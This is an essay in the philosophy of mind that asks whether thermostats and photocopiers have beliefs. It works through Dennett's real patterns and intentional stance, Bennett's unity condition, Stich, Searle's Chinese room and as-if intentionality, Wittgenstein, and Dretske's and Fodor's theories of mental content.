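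Transmitting a frame by listing its dots one at a time takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clear, it is shorter to state the rule and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot from 900, so a frame with nine wrong dots needs 90 bits for the exceptions and a few more for the rule. This method saves fewer bits as the noise grows, and for the frame with no visible bars it takes, on average, slightly more than 900. Dennett draws on the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who calls a series random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody ever thinks of that description.

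Dennett then turns to Conway's Life, the world of on and off cells in which McCarthy placed his imaginary robots. A pattern of about ten trillion cells could contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Nothing in this world is hidden, so anyone who applies Conway's rule can predict it with certainty, but that means calculating trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand steps. Someone who realises that the pattern is playing chess can predict its next move just by finding the best move for White. She may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the machine. But the shortcut is useful even if she knows the physics completely.

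Dennett calls his position mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody could find by taking an object apart but which help explain how it moves. His position falls between those of Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland. Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, rather like sentences in an inner language, while Churchland expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs with something better.

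Dennett's mild realism has the surprising consequence that two conflicting accounts of a person's beliefs could both describe real patterns, with no deeper fact about what the person truly believed. Suppose that Brown and Jones each work out a set of beliefs and desires for a woman named Ella, and that both predict her behavior well. Brown's account implies that she will kill herself, and Jones's implies that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. By the same reasoning, Dennett could accept both of the rival tables for the thermostat, one based on the bend of its strip and the other on its contact. McCarthy hoped that such ties would not occur in practice. Dennett agrees that they are negligible for people, and uses McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms to explain why.

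Comparing the lengths of descriptions also helps with the lectern. "It stays where it is" describes everything the lectern does, and adding a belief about the centre of the world doesn't make the description any shorter. Unfortunately, the same is true of the thermostat. Suppose someone notes the position of its contact every minute for a day, which gives 1,440 entries. In the room with the eighty-minute cycle, "closed for twenty minutes, open for sixty, eighteen times over" replaces the whole list. If the weather changes, "closes at 19 °C, opens at 21 °C" is enough, given a record of the temperature. The thermostat's behaviour has a real pattern, but we can describe it just as briefly without mentioning belief. The Martian argument was about patterns that only the intentional stance captures, so it supports attributing beliefs to the stockbroker but not to the thermostat.

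### The enriched thermostat

Another of Dennett's arguments starts from the thermostat. In *True Believers* he grants it, "going along with the gag", about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and that turning on the boiler will make the room warmer. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. We can really say only that it believes that some A is too F, and that if it wants A to be less F it should do K.

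Dennett uses letters because the same control mechanism could do other jobs. A float in a water tank could replace the bimetal strip, and the circuit could run a pump. The contact would then close when the water is low and open when it is high. The state that was a belief that the room is too cold would become a belief that the tank is too empty, though only the mechanism's attachments had changed. With other attachments, it could control the speed of a train. Dennett concludes that the mechanism's link with heat is too thin to give its states much meaning. Its beliefs are about a particular boiler only because it is fastened to that boiler.

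Dennett then adds to the thermostat piece by piece. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel for the boiler, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. He points out that these additions make the inside of the device vastly more complicated, especially if the eye is general-purpose and doesn't only detect shivering.

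Each addition rules out some of the other jobs the device could do. If we connected the enriched device to a water tank, its eye would detect shivering people at times unrelated to the water level, and it would keep ordering fuel that the pump couldn't burn. Its states also affect one another more. It can conclude from the thermometer, a remark or the calendar that the room is cold, and use that conclusion to decide whether to buy fuel or look for a draught. Eventually, Dennett says, we can't imagine any other situation in which the device would work. At that point we say that it has beliefs about heat and this very room.

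Dennett describes a two-way constraint between the enriched device and its surroundings. In any one state, the device needs very particular surroundings to work properly. If they change, it detects the change and moves into a state that suits the new surroundings. People loosely call this having a picture of the world inside. Dennett holds that we first find that the intentional stance works on a system, and then interpret some of its inner states as representations because of how they guide its behavior.

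Dennett believes that this process contains "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. Each added sense or skill rules out some alternative interpretations, but a few remain even for a human being. Dennett uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone moved there overnight would notice nothing, just as the simple thermostat can't tell a room from a tank. The thermostat has a great many twin worlds, some of them very different from each other, while ours would have to be almost perfect copies of Earth. Since the same kind of ambiguity remains for both thermostats and people, Dennett sees a difference of degree between them, though one so large that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person works. Whether small steps can add up to a difference in kind is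 a separate question.

A photocopier is slightly closer to having beliefs than a thermostat is, because its states are somewhat more about sheets of paper than the thermostat's are about heat. Its jam check would work just as well on boxes moving along a conveyor belt if someone adjusted the times. But it could not control the level of a tank, because it needs separate objects, each with a front and a back edge, travelling at a known speed.

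### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of Dennett's approach but thinks it needs a stricter rule. Physical and chemical explanations go deeper than explanations in terms of belief, so we need a reason to use the shallower kind. One could answer that we often don't know the physics, or that no reason is needed because everyone is free to choose a stance. Bennett thinks Dennett sometimes relies on the first answer and often sounds as though he relies on the second, which lets thermostats count as having beliefs and "makes some people's blood boil". According to Bennett, Dennett should answer that belief and desire can unite behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common.

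Under Bennett's unity condition, we should explain an animal's behaviour by its beliefs and wants only if doing so unites behaviour that no single trigger or mechanism covers. Whenever a certain sea animal picks up a trace of one chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. The link between the chemical and the movement fully explains this behaviour, so we have no grounds for saying that the animal thinks there is food about. Another animal might respond to many different smells and sounds by running, swimming, climbing or killing. The situations have in common only that the animal can do something in them that will bring it food, or that they closely resemble situations in which it can. The movements have in common only that they tend to bring it food. If we say that this animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, we can predict that it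 will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how.

A thermostat doesn't qualify as having beliefs because, as Bennett points out in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, a single mechanism explains all the behaviour that might tempt us to mention its goals. He agrees with Dennett that belief is a matter of degree, but adds that a thing can fall below the bottom of the scale. He doesn't rule thermostats out for being man-made, and he ranks them above vending machines. A thermostat has at least the outline of a goal, since it does what will bring the room to 20 °C, whereas a vending machine does nothing to get coins put into it.

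Bennett does not discuss photocopiers, but we can apply his condition to them. The empty-tray light fails it, because the light always comes on in the same way, when the feeler drops and the sensor changes state. The jam check is a better candidate. In the machine with the four timed checks, a sheet can be late reaching or leaving either sensor. The sensor detects no paper in two of these cases and detects paper in the other two, so the four share no single stimulus. They are alike in that the paper is not where it should be. However, the processor handles all four by comparing a signal with a timetable, and this one procedure explains the lights.

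The copier also has only one response, whatever has gone wrong. It fails the test, though by less than the thermostat does, and would come closer to passing if it dealt with a jam by reversing the rollers, slowing the next sheet or using another route, depending on where the paper had stuck.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that the condition can mark the boundary between real and apparent belief. A concept that one theorist considers unifying may strike another as inflated shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms", meaning a list of fixed responses to particular stimuli. He asks how flexible a system must be before it counts as having real beliefs, and notes that even human engineers range from brilliant to doltish and habit-bound. In his view, no system, human or otherwise, responds perfectly to reasons, and systems can only approximate this ideal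 more or less closely, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one.

The reply works against anyone who wants a sharp boundary, but Bennett doesn't need one. He asks whether the unifying description lets us predict new behaviour. An animal that has run, swum and climbed for food will probably dig for it too, because evolution has given it many ways of getting food, or because it has learned them. Dennett agrees. However long we watched a thermostat, we would have no reason to expect it to find a new way of warming the room. The two philosophers therefore differ mainly about what to call thermostats, which Dennett places at the very bottom of the scale and Bennett places just below it.

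### Stich's objection

Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, reprinted in his collected papers, objects that the intentional stance assumes rationality, while people are often irrational. An ideally rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never hold two that conflict. Stich imagines an astronaut who sends his craft into a spin because he made a mistake in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both explanations are ordinary, but neither makes sense for an ideally rational agent.

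In 1971 Dennett claimed that when a prediction fails, we look for a missing piece of information or a different goal before we question the person's rationality. Stich thinks this is wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich first supposes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or that he is cheating.

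Stich sees two ways out for Dennett. One is to keep the ideal of rationality and say that talk of belief stops applying where rationality fails. Stich doesn't think evolution ensures that such failures are rare, because natural selection often favours useful errors. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every similar food will have many false beliefs but a good chance of surviving. The other way is to allow for imperfect believers, with particular weaknesses of memory or reasoning. Stich prefers this, and quotes Dennett both leaning towards it and resisting it. In one passage where he resists it, Dennett compares building a permitted level of error into the theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it has no more than a certain number of illegal moves.

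Dennett's answer in *True Believers* is closer to the second way. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances require, and where someone seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes. *Real Patterns* adds that a pattern can be real and useful even when it contains noise, which explains why the stance still predicts people who sometimes make mistakes. Dennett's account works less well for the boy, because we can say exactly what he believes about the change, and if he always forgets to carry, his errors form a pattern of their own.

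Oddly, the objection also implies that a thermostat fits the ideal of rationality better than the boy does, because it never forgets anything or makes a mistake in arithmetic. Dennett can answer that this matters little because the thermostat's beliefs allow so few predictions.

Stich would compare believers with ourselves instead of with an ideal. On his account, when we say that someone believes it is cold, we mean that the person is in a state similar to the one that would make us sincerely say "It is cold." One way such states can be similar is in the conclusions they lead to. The boy is similar enough to us, but a thermostat draws no conclusions, so on this view it is hard to say that it believes anything in particular.

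Stich's last point starts from a concession Dennett made in a 1980 reply to him. Dennett accepted that some discoveries could show that apparent people were not believers, for example that they were organic puppets controlled remotely by Martians. But we could predict the puppets' behaviour from the intentional stance as well as we predict anyone's. Stich concludes that whether something has beliefs, in the ordinary sense, depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. A defender of Dennett could reply that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martians, since anyone who knew what the Martians wanted could predict the puppets better still. Someone could likewise say that the only beliefs and wishes connected with a thermostat are those of the people who designed it and set the dial.

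## Searle's case that the talk is only as-if

John Searle's position rests on the idea behind Stich's puppets, that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) attacks what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He doesn't object to weak AI, which uses computers only as a tool for studying the mind. Searle discusses McCarthy's thermostat in a digression on what he thinks a theory of mind has to do.

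### The hunk of metal on the wall

Searle argues that a theory of mind has to separate systems that have minds from systems that don't, or it can't explain what is special about minds. The difference must also lie in the systems themselves. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds. He then quotes McCarthy's remark that thermostats "can be said to have beliefs" and asks readers to take it seriously. He reads the remark as meaning that the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs in exactly the same sense that our spouses and children do.

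Searle rejects this for two reasons. He says the study of the mind starts with certain facts, including that humans have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. If a theory implies otherwise, he counts that as a counterexample to the theory. He also thinks that if McCarthy were right, minds would be everywhere, and strong AI could never explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

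Searle admits that he asserts the first point without argument. It has some force, because a theory of belief has to be tested against something, and clear cases are the natural place to start. But people have been wrong about clear cases. It once seemed clear that whales were fish, and zoologists were right to classify them otherwise. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, remarks that common sense has an embarrassing history of giving way to scientific revolutions. Dennett also notices that Searle's later book describes his opponents' claims as seeming obviously false "to me at least", and welcomes this as a sign that Searle now accepts the burden of proof.

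Searle's second point goes further than McCarthy's remark. McCarthy ascribed beliefs to most machines "capable of problem solving performance", but Searle extends this to most of the machines in the room, including the light switch. McCarthy's reply excludes light switches and telephones. And a theory that gives thermostats a little belief might still explain what is special about people. Similarly, physicists can explain why steam burns us and ice doesn't, even though ice also contains some thermal energy.

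### What real beliefs are like

Searle asks what it would take to show that the thermostat had real beliefs, and lists some features of real beliefs, three of them technical. A belief has propositional content, which is what the person believes, such as that the room is cold. It has conditions of satisfaction, which are what must be the case for the belief to be true. It also has a direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if the two differ, the belief is wrong. A desire has the opposite direction of fit. Someone who wants a warmer room isn't mistaken if the room is cold, and may try to warm it.

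The other features are more familiar. Beliefs can be strong or weak; nervous, anxious or secure; and dogmatic, rational or superstitious. They range from blind faiths to "hesitant cogitations". Searle concludes that the thermostat "is not a candidate" without checking it against each feature.

The thermostat comes closer to having the technical features than Searle implies. McCarthy's table gives it the content "The room is too cold", and for a thermostat set to 20 °C the condition of satisfaction would be a room below 19 °C. It also has something like both directions of fit, since the strip bends to match the room's temperature and the furnace changes that temperature to match the dial. Searle could object that the content is ours, because we wrote the table.

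The thermostat has none of the familiar features. Its contact is either open or closed, with no state in between that could count as being nearly sure. The strip is straighter at 15 °C than at 18 °C, but this corresponds to a colder room, not a firmer conviction. Nor can the thermostat be dogmatic or rational, because those are ways of treating evidence, and it has only one source of evidence and nothing to weigh it against. The copier with the stuck registration lever isn't dogmatic either, even though it turns its jam lights back on however often the user finds the paper path empty. A dogmatic person disregards contrary evidence, but the copier's processor never receives any.

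It is less clear how much these failures matter. Searle ascribes mental states to dogs and monkeys, and a dog can hesitate but perhaps can't have blind faith. So a believer doesn't have to meet every item on the list, and Searle doesn't say which items are essential. The list works better as a reminder of how much we normally expect of anything that has beliefs. Anyone who takes the thin literal reading of "The copier knows it's out of paper" has to give up nearly all of these expectations.

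### The man in the copier

The paper's main argument is a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. People outside send in stories and questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he sends back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that having the right inputs, outputs and program can't be enough for understanding, since he has all three and doesn't understand.

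McCarthy and Dennett both hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them fits its behaviour well enough. If Searle is right, even a perfect fit isn't enough for a system to have beliefs, and the fit for a thermostat is very modest.

A thermostat has no program and no symbols, though, and the warmth of the room acts directly on the strip. Some of Searle's critics thought the Chinese room lacked this sort of contact with the world, and proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and working arms and legs. Searle replies by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

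We could put him inside a copier too. Suppose he has a clock and a small lamp that stays lit while the registration lever is over. His instructions are to press a button if the lamp is still lit at 6.50 seconds. He would catch every sheet that stuck at the rollers without knowing that the job involved paper.

Other critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees, saying he understands English, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he insists that a computer's understanding is "zero," not partial like his understanding of German. In 1992 he described consciousness similarly, as an on/off switch that becomes a rheostat, or dimmer, once it is on. So he accepts a scale among beings that have minds, but denies that thermostats, adding machines or programmed computers are on it.

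The most relevant reply here is that the man is only part of a larger system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the scraps of paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

McCarthy defends the critics in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks that Jekyll does, provided that he meets certain other conditions for understanding, which McCarthy doesn't list. Hyde carries out the program that specifies Jekyll, much as one computer program can run another, whereas Stevenson's characters seem to take turns with one body. McCarthy adds that a program that understands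 is no more a theory of understanding than a man who understands is. It can at most illustrate one. So even a machine with beliefs would not by itself explain belief.

Another commentary in the journal that published Searle's article, Donald Walter's *The Thermostat and the Philosophy Professor*, parodies Searle's treatment of the system as a whole. A bimetal strip can't keep a room at the right temperature and neither can a furnace, but the two together can. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a whole can never do what its parts can't, but it isn't enough to rebut Searle's argument. We can check with a thermometer that the strip and the furnace keep the room warm, but nobody has a similar way to check that Jekyll understands Chinese. Searle's critics have only the quality of the answers to go on, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough.

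### Thirsty people, thirsty lawns and French sentences

In 1992 Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, explains what he thinks people are doing when they say such things about machines. He compares three statements:

- "I am now thirsty" literally ascribes a mental state to the speaker. If it is true, he has a feeling of thirst, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, and a person's belief that it is raining is another example.
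- "My lawn is thirsty" is a metaphor. The lawn is short of water, as a thirsty person would be, and nothing more. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and warns that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all.
- The third statement is that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". This is literally true, but the same marks might have meant something else or nothing. The sentence has derived intentionality, because its meaning comes from the people who use it.

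Searle calls a mental state "intrinsic" to mean only that it is real and not borrowed. His example is his own desire for a cold beer. He isn't suggesting that such states are mysterious or beyond scientific study.

Searle says that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture, but he regards both remarks as only as-if. He thinks they are harmless as long as nobody takes them literally now, and he expects them to acquire new literal meanings eventually as the metaphors die. In his 1980 paper, he says we talk about machines this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes. We therefore find it natural to say that an automatic door "knows when to open". That may be true of doors and thermostats, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people also say that lawns are thirsty and that lightning wants to reach the ground,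 and neither is a tool.

### Where the copier's message belongs

A copier's "Out of paper" message has derived intentionality. It is about the tray because English speakers use those words that way and the manufacturer chose them. If a broken sensor triggers the message when the tray is full, the message is literally false.

The state that triggers the message is harder to classify. The engineers meant the paper-end sensor's signal to stand for an empty tray, and they programmed the processor to respond to it that way. The signal therefore also has derived intentionality, like the "0" on Minolta's service screen. *Intentionality and Perception*, a thesis on Searle (Jafarov 2019), supports this reading. It says that artifacts have derived intentionality in the sense that we assign them tasks and interpret what they do in light of them. An artifact can succeed or fail at its task just as a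 sentence can be true or false.

But someone who says that the copier knows it is out of paper is ascribing knowledge to the copier, not describing what the signal means to an engineer. On Searle's view, this ascription is only as-if. The same sensor state can come under both headings because Searle is classifying what we say about things, not the things themselves.

This distinction lets Searle keep much of what McCarthy valued in talk of false beliefs. A technician can say that the signal is false, look for its cause and clean the lever without assuming that the copier believes anything.

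### If a thermostat, why not a stone?

Searle also argues that we cannot drop the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality. Everything follows the laws of nature, so everything behaves with enough regularity to seem as if it were following a rule or acting on a desire. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule *s* = ½*gt*². If behaving as if one had a mind were the same as having one, the stone and everything else in the universe would have a mind, which Searle considers absurd.

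McCarthy and Dennett can both deny that the stone wants to reach the centre of the earth. We can already use the formula to calculate where it will be at every moment, so attributing the desire to it adds nothing. McCarthy would drop the desire under his rule of economy, and Dennett would dismiss it for the same reason he dismisses the lectern's. Jafarov, who mostly sides with Searle, calls the argument unfair to Dennett because Dennett foresaw it and can answer it within his own theory.

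But a test strict enough to exclude the stone may exclude the thermostat too, because we can also predict everything a thermostat does from its two switching temperatures. McCarthy and Dennett could relax the test and require only that a system measure something and act on the result. This would include the thermostat and exclude the stone, but it would also include many things that few people think of as having beliefs.

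Another of Searle's examples is the gut, which he quotes a pharmacology journal as calling "a highly intelligent organ" with a "highly developed decision making ability". The gut senses the quantity, viscosity and chemical composition of the food inside it and adjusts its contractions in response. This is feedback control, and it is more elaborate than a thermostat's. If the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, it is hard to see why the gut shouldn't believe that the food is too thick. The gut is a better example than the stone, which makes Searle's argument look stronger than it is because his opponents have ways of excluding it. But Dennett, who is willing to apply the intentional stance to clams and apple trees, might simply accept that the gut has beliefs.

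Searle concedes that there are marginal cases, such as grasshoppers and fleas, but says they don't abolish the distinction. Dennett replies by imagining neurophysiologists who study a spider and find it natural to say that one state of its nervous system represents where a fly is in the web, and that two others represent the best and second-best routes to the fly. Searle holds that no state is about anything unless it could in principle become conscious, so in his view these descriptions are literally true if the spider is conscious and merely metaphorical if it isn't. The scientists don't know whether the spider is conscious, so they can't tell whether their descriptions are literal.

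This is awkward for Searle but doesn't refute him, since a question can have an answer that nobody knows yet. He suggests that scientists might find out by identifying what causes consciousness in human brains and then looking for the same thing in snakes and mites.

Dennett's other complaint is more damaging. To keep metaphor out of biology, Searle has to deny that the heart has any function apart from the effects we happen to value. Only things that conscious designers made for a purpose would have real functions. It would then be a fact that a copier's feeler is for detecting paper, but not that an eagle's wings are for flying.

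### Is human intentionality borrowed too?

Dennett also challenges the distinction by arguing that our own intentionality is derived. In a passage Jafarov quotes, he adopts Richard Dawkins's description of living things as "survival machines" that natural selection has designed for the benefit of their genes. If so, our intentionality comes from that of our "selfish" genes, which is as-if intentionality if anything is. Dennett asks how literal intentionality could depend on metaphorical intentionality, and recommends dropping the distinction.

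Jafarov replies that "derived" has two meanings. A sentence derives its meaning from people who use it to say something. Genes produced our brains through evolution, but they have never used us to say anything or assigned a meaning to our thoughts. Our intentionality may therefore originate in our genes without being borrowed from them the way the meaning of "Out of paper" is borrowed from English speakers.

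This refutes the claim that human beings borrow their meaning as copier messages do. But Dennett can still ask why a designer couldn't make what natural selection made without any purpose. Searle thinks a designer could make a machine that thinks, if it duplicated whatever in the brain produces thought. He allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and compares this to asking whether a plant could carry out photosynthesis without chlorophyll. So for Searle, the thermostat fails to think because it lacks what he calls the causal powers of a brain, not because somebody built it.

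Searle can't say what those powers are, and he regards finding out as a job for science. His confidence that the thermostat lacks them must therefore rest on the obvious facts from which he started. Those facts are a reasonable basis for excluding a strip of brass and steel, because nobody has any reason to think that it does what brains do, but they are a weaker basis for excluding everything that isn't a brain.

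### A different reason for saying no

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) offers another way to argue against McCarthy. In section 281 he says that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, hears, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious. In section 360 he imagines someone protesting that a machine surely can't think, and denies that this is an empirical statement. He adds that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think, though we also say it of dolls and, no doubt, of spirits.

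On this view, people learn the word "believe" among creatures that hesitate, look again, change their minds and act surprised. A thermostat does so little that nothing it does could count as being surprised that the room was warm, so if someone says in earnest that it has a belief, it is unclear what they mean. This argument doesn't depend on scientists having examined thermostats and found no beliefs inside. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, take a similar approach to neuroscience. They say that philosophy can help scientists only by clarifying the concepts they use, not by offering theories of its own. Bennett here is the neuroscientist M. R. Bennett, not the philosopher who proposed the unity condition.

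Searle reaches much the same verdict on thermostats as Wittgenstein, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the brain's power to produce mental states is an empirical fact, and that behaviour is only evidence of those states, not part of them. For Wittgenstein, behaviour is part of what gives words for mental states their meaning.

The two views differ over a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle says we would naturally ascribe a mind to it, but should stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, and regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". A follower of Wittgenstein has no such reason to stop, because the robot still behaves like a living human being. The views also differ over a lump of tissue that had all the causal powers of a brain but could never do anything. Searle could say it had beliefs, while a follower of Wittgenstein would ask what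 that could mean.

The appeal to use faces a difficulty, because people usefully say that thermostats and copiers think things. If use gives words their meaning, this use may seem to count too. Wittgenstein's mention of dolls suggests an answer. A child who says that her doll is in pain learned the word from people who hurt themselves, and extends it in play. A technician who says that the copier thinks its tray is empty also learned "thinks" from people, but extends it to direct a colleague to the sensor. He doesn't go on to ask whether the copier is sure, or what besides the sensor made it think so, as he might about the colleague.

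## Views on which belief needs something a thermostat lacks

Searle leaves it to scientists to find out what a thermostat lacks. Other philosophers hold threshold views of belief and try to state the missing condition exactly. We can check most of their conditions against a bimetal strip or a paper sensor without first knowing how brains produce thought.

### Who wired the strip to the furnace

In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that machines, including the most advanced computers of the time, lacked something essential to a rational agent. He accepted that the symbols in a computer mean something to us, but argued that their meaning makes no difference to what the machine does with them. A calculator that adds 3 and 4 would light the same segments of its display even if its users took the numerals to stand for days of the week.

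In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske turned this complaint into a condition for belief. The condition depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which Dretske restates in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004). A triggering cause comes before its effect, and effects of that kind regularly follow it. A structuring cause is what makes the triggering cause have that effect. When a room cools to 19 °C and the furnace starts, the fall in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the work of the engineer and the electrician, who connected the strip to the furnace rather than to the doorbell.

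The engineer chose the strip because its bend indicates the temperature. So what the strip indicates helps explain why the furnace starts, but only through the engineer, who knew about the bend and wanted a furnace that would come on in the cold. For Dretske, an inner state is a belief only if it came to influence behaviour because of what it indicates, and not through anyone else's beliefs.

Dretske thinks this happens only through learning. In one of his examples, a jay eats a monarch butterfly and vomits, because monarchs store a poison from the plants they ate as caterpillars. Before this meal, the brain state that went with seeing such wings didn't stop the jay from eating. Afterwards the same state makes it turn away, because that state indicated something poisonous. If wings like that had belonged to harmless butterflies, the jay would still be eating them. The jay now also avoids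 viceroy butterflies, which look like monarchs but in Dretske's story are good to eat. It is wrong about them because of what it learned from the monarch.

The thermostat and the photocopier both fail this condition. A programmer chose the copier's time limits, and the copier will apply them after its thousandth false alarm as it did after its first. Some animal behaviour also fails the condition. Certain moths inherit a connection between hearing a bat and diving. Natural selection favoured this connection because the sound indicated bats to the moths' ancestors, but nothing the sound has indicated in an individual moth's own life explains why it dives. Dretske therefore explains the dive without crediting the moth with a belief.

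Dretske's condition makes belief depend on the past. Suppose lightning struck a swamp and, by chance, produced an exact copy of the trained jay. The copy would turn away from monarchs just as promptly, but it has learned nothing, so on his view it believes nothing about them. Dretske was willing to accept consequences like this. They are harder to accept for anyone who thinks belief should help explain what a bird does next, because the two birds will do the same things.

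It is also hard to combine what a state indicates with what it is for. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation in terms of reliable correlation and biological function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory. A state might have such a function without the reliable correlation. Suppose a rabbit bolts at every rustle, and nine times out of ten there is no fox. Its alarm is a poor indicator of foxes, but may still have the function of warning about them, because the tenth alarm saves the rabbit's life.

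### Is the copier wrong, or only broken?

A belief can be false, so any account of belief has to allow for misrepresentation, in which a state represents things as they are not. A part can fail without misrepresenting anything, as when a drive belt snaps. The copier with the stuck registration lever, which turns on its jam lights when the paper path is clear, is a good test case because it might be misrepresenting the paper path or might merely have a failed part.

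In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske distinguishes two senses of "means". In the natural sense, nothing can mean what is false. Spots mean measles only if the patient has measles, and if something else caused them, the mistake belongs to the doctor who thought they meant measles. But as Feser (2010) explains, we ordinarily take the ringing of a faulty doorbell to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the doorbell's function is to signal that. Dretske calls this functional meaning, and it can be false.

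The copier's signal naturally means only that the lever is over, which is true. Functionally it means that paper is at the rollers, which is false. But this function comes from the engineers, as the signal's meaning does on Searle's view. If they had fitted the same lever to find out whether levers of that design tend to stick, the same signal in the same machine would be correct. So the copier is broken and its message is false, but this doesn't show that the copier itself is wrong about the paper.

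That would require a function that nobody assigned, and Dretske looks for one in biology. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so the bacteria swim down, away from surface water that contains too much oxygen for them. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into that water, where they die. We could say that the magnets misrepresented the direction of safe water, or that they correctly indicated the direction of the magnetic field around them, which was no longer a good guide to safety. Dretske finds nothing in the needs of such a simple creature that decides between these descriptions.

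Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984. If dogs and blows to the head both cause a state, we need a reason to say the state means "dog" and not "dog or blow to the head", since on the second reading it is never wrong. The copier's signal might mean "paper at the rollers or stuck lever", and then the jam lights are right every time.

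Dretske's answer again relies on learning. Suppose an animal can recognise a predator by its shape, its smell or its call, and each of these produces the same inner state. The state can't mean just one of the three, since the others produce it too, but it could mean "this shape or this smell or this call". If the animal can learn a new sign of the predator, however, that list will become out of date, and the only thing the state will have meant throughout is the predator. The copier has one lever and can't add to its list. A critic can reply that the state's meaning changes whenever the list grows, and Dretske needs a further reason to say that it stays the same.

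Fodor preferred a solution that doesn't involve history. Both dogs and a blow to the head can make someone think "dog". The blow can do so only because dogs do, but dogs would still make her think it even if blows to the head never did. He held that a state is about whichever of its causes the others depend on in this one-sided way.

If we move the copier's lever slightly so that sheets no longer touch it, paper will stop causing the signal, but a stuck lever will still cause it. If we instead disconnect the lever from the signal, neither paper nor a stuck lever will cause it. The signal's connection with paper therefore depends on its connection with the lever, but not the other way round, so by Fodor's rule the signal is about the lever and is correct.

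Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects that theories of this kind have trouble with states that are wrong in the same way every time. Our colour experience may be an example, since it is always mistaken if nothing really has the colours we experience. A copier whose lever had stuck at the factory would be a simpler example. Its signal has never varied with the presence of paper. Unless we appeal to the engineers' intentions, nothing connects the signal with paper, and we have no grounds for calling it false.

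No solution to the disjunction problem satisfies everyone. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on The Brains Blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught. They said it was accepted wisdom there that no one had ever properly solved the problem. The post still credits the theories with important progress. The theories mostly agree, though, that the copier is broken and is wrong about the paper only by the standards of the people who made it.

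### Crumpled shirts

Fodor also proposed a threshold, in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations*. He explained human behaviour by inner representations, and wanted to answer the objection that he would then have to attribute them to paramecia, which are single-celled pond organisms, and eventually to thermostats.

Fodor's condition concerns the properties that a system can respond to. A paramecium responds to properties that appear in laws of nature, such as the intensity of light. People also respond to properties that appear in no law, such as being a crumpled shirt. The laws of expansion connect heat with the bending of a thermostat's metal strip, but no law directly connects crumpled shirts with anything in a nervous system. To notice a crumpled shirt, a person therefore has to detect its outline and texture and conclude that it is a crumpled shirt, which requires representing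 it as one. According to the blog The Grice Club (2020), Fodor was particularly impressed by how many such properties people are sensitive to.

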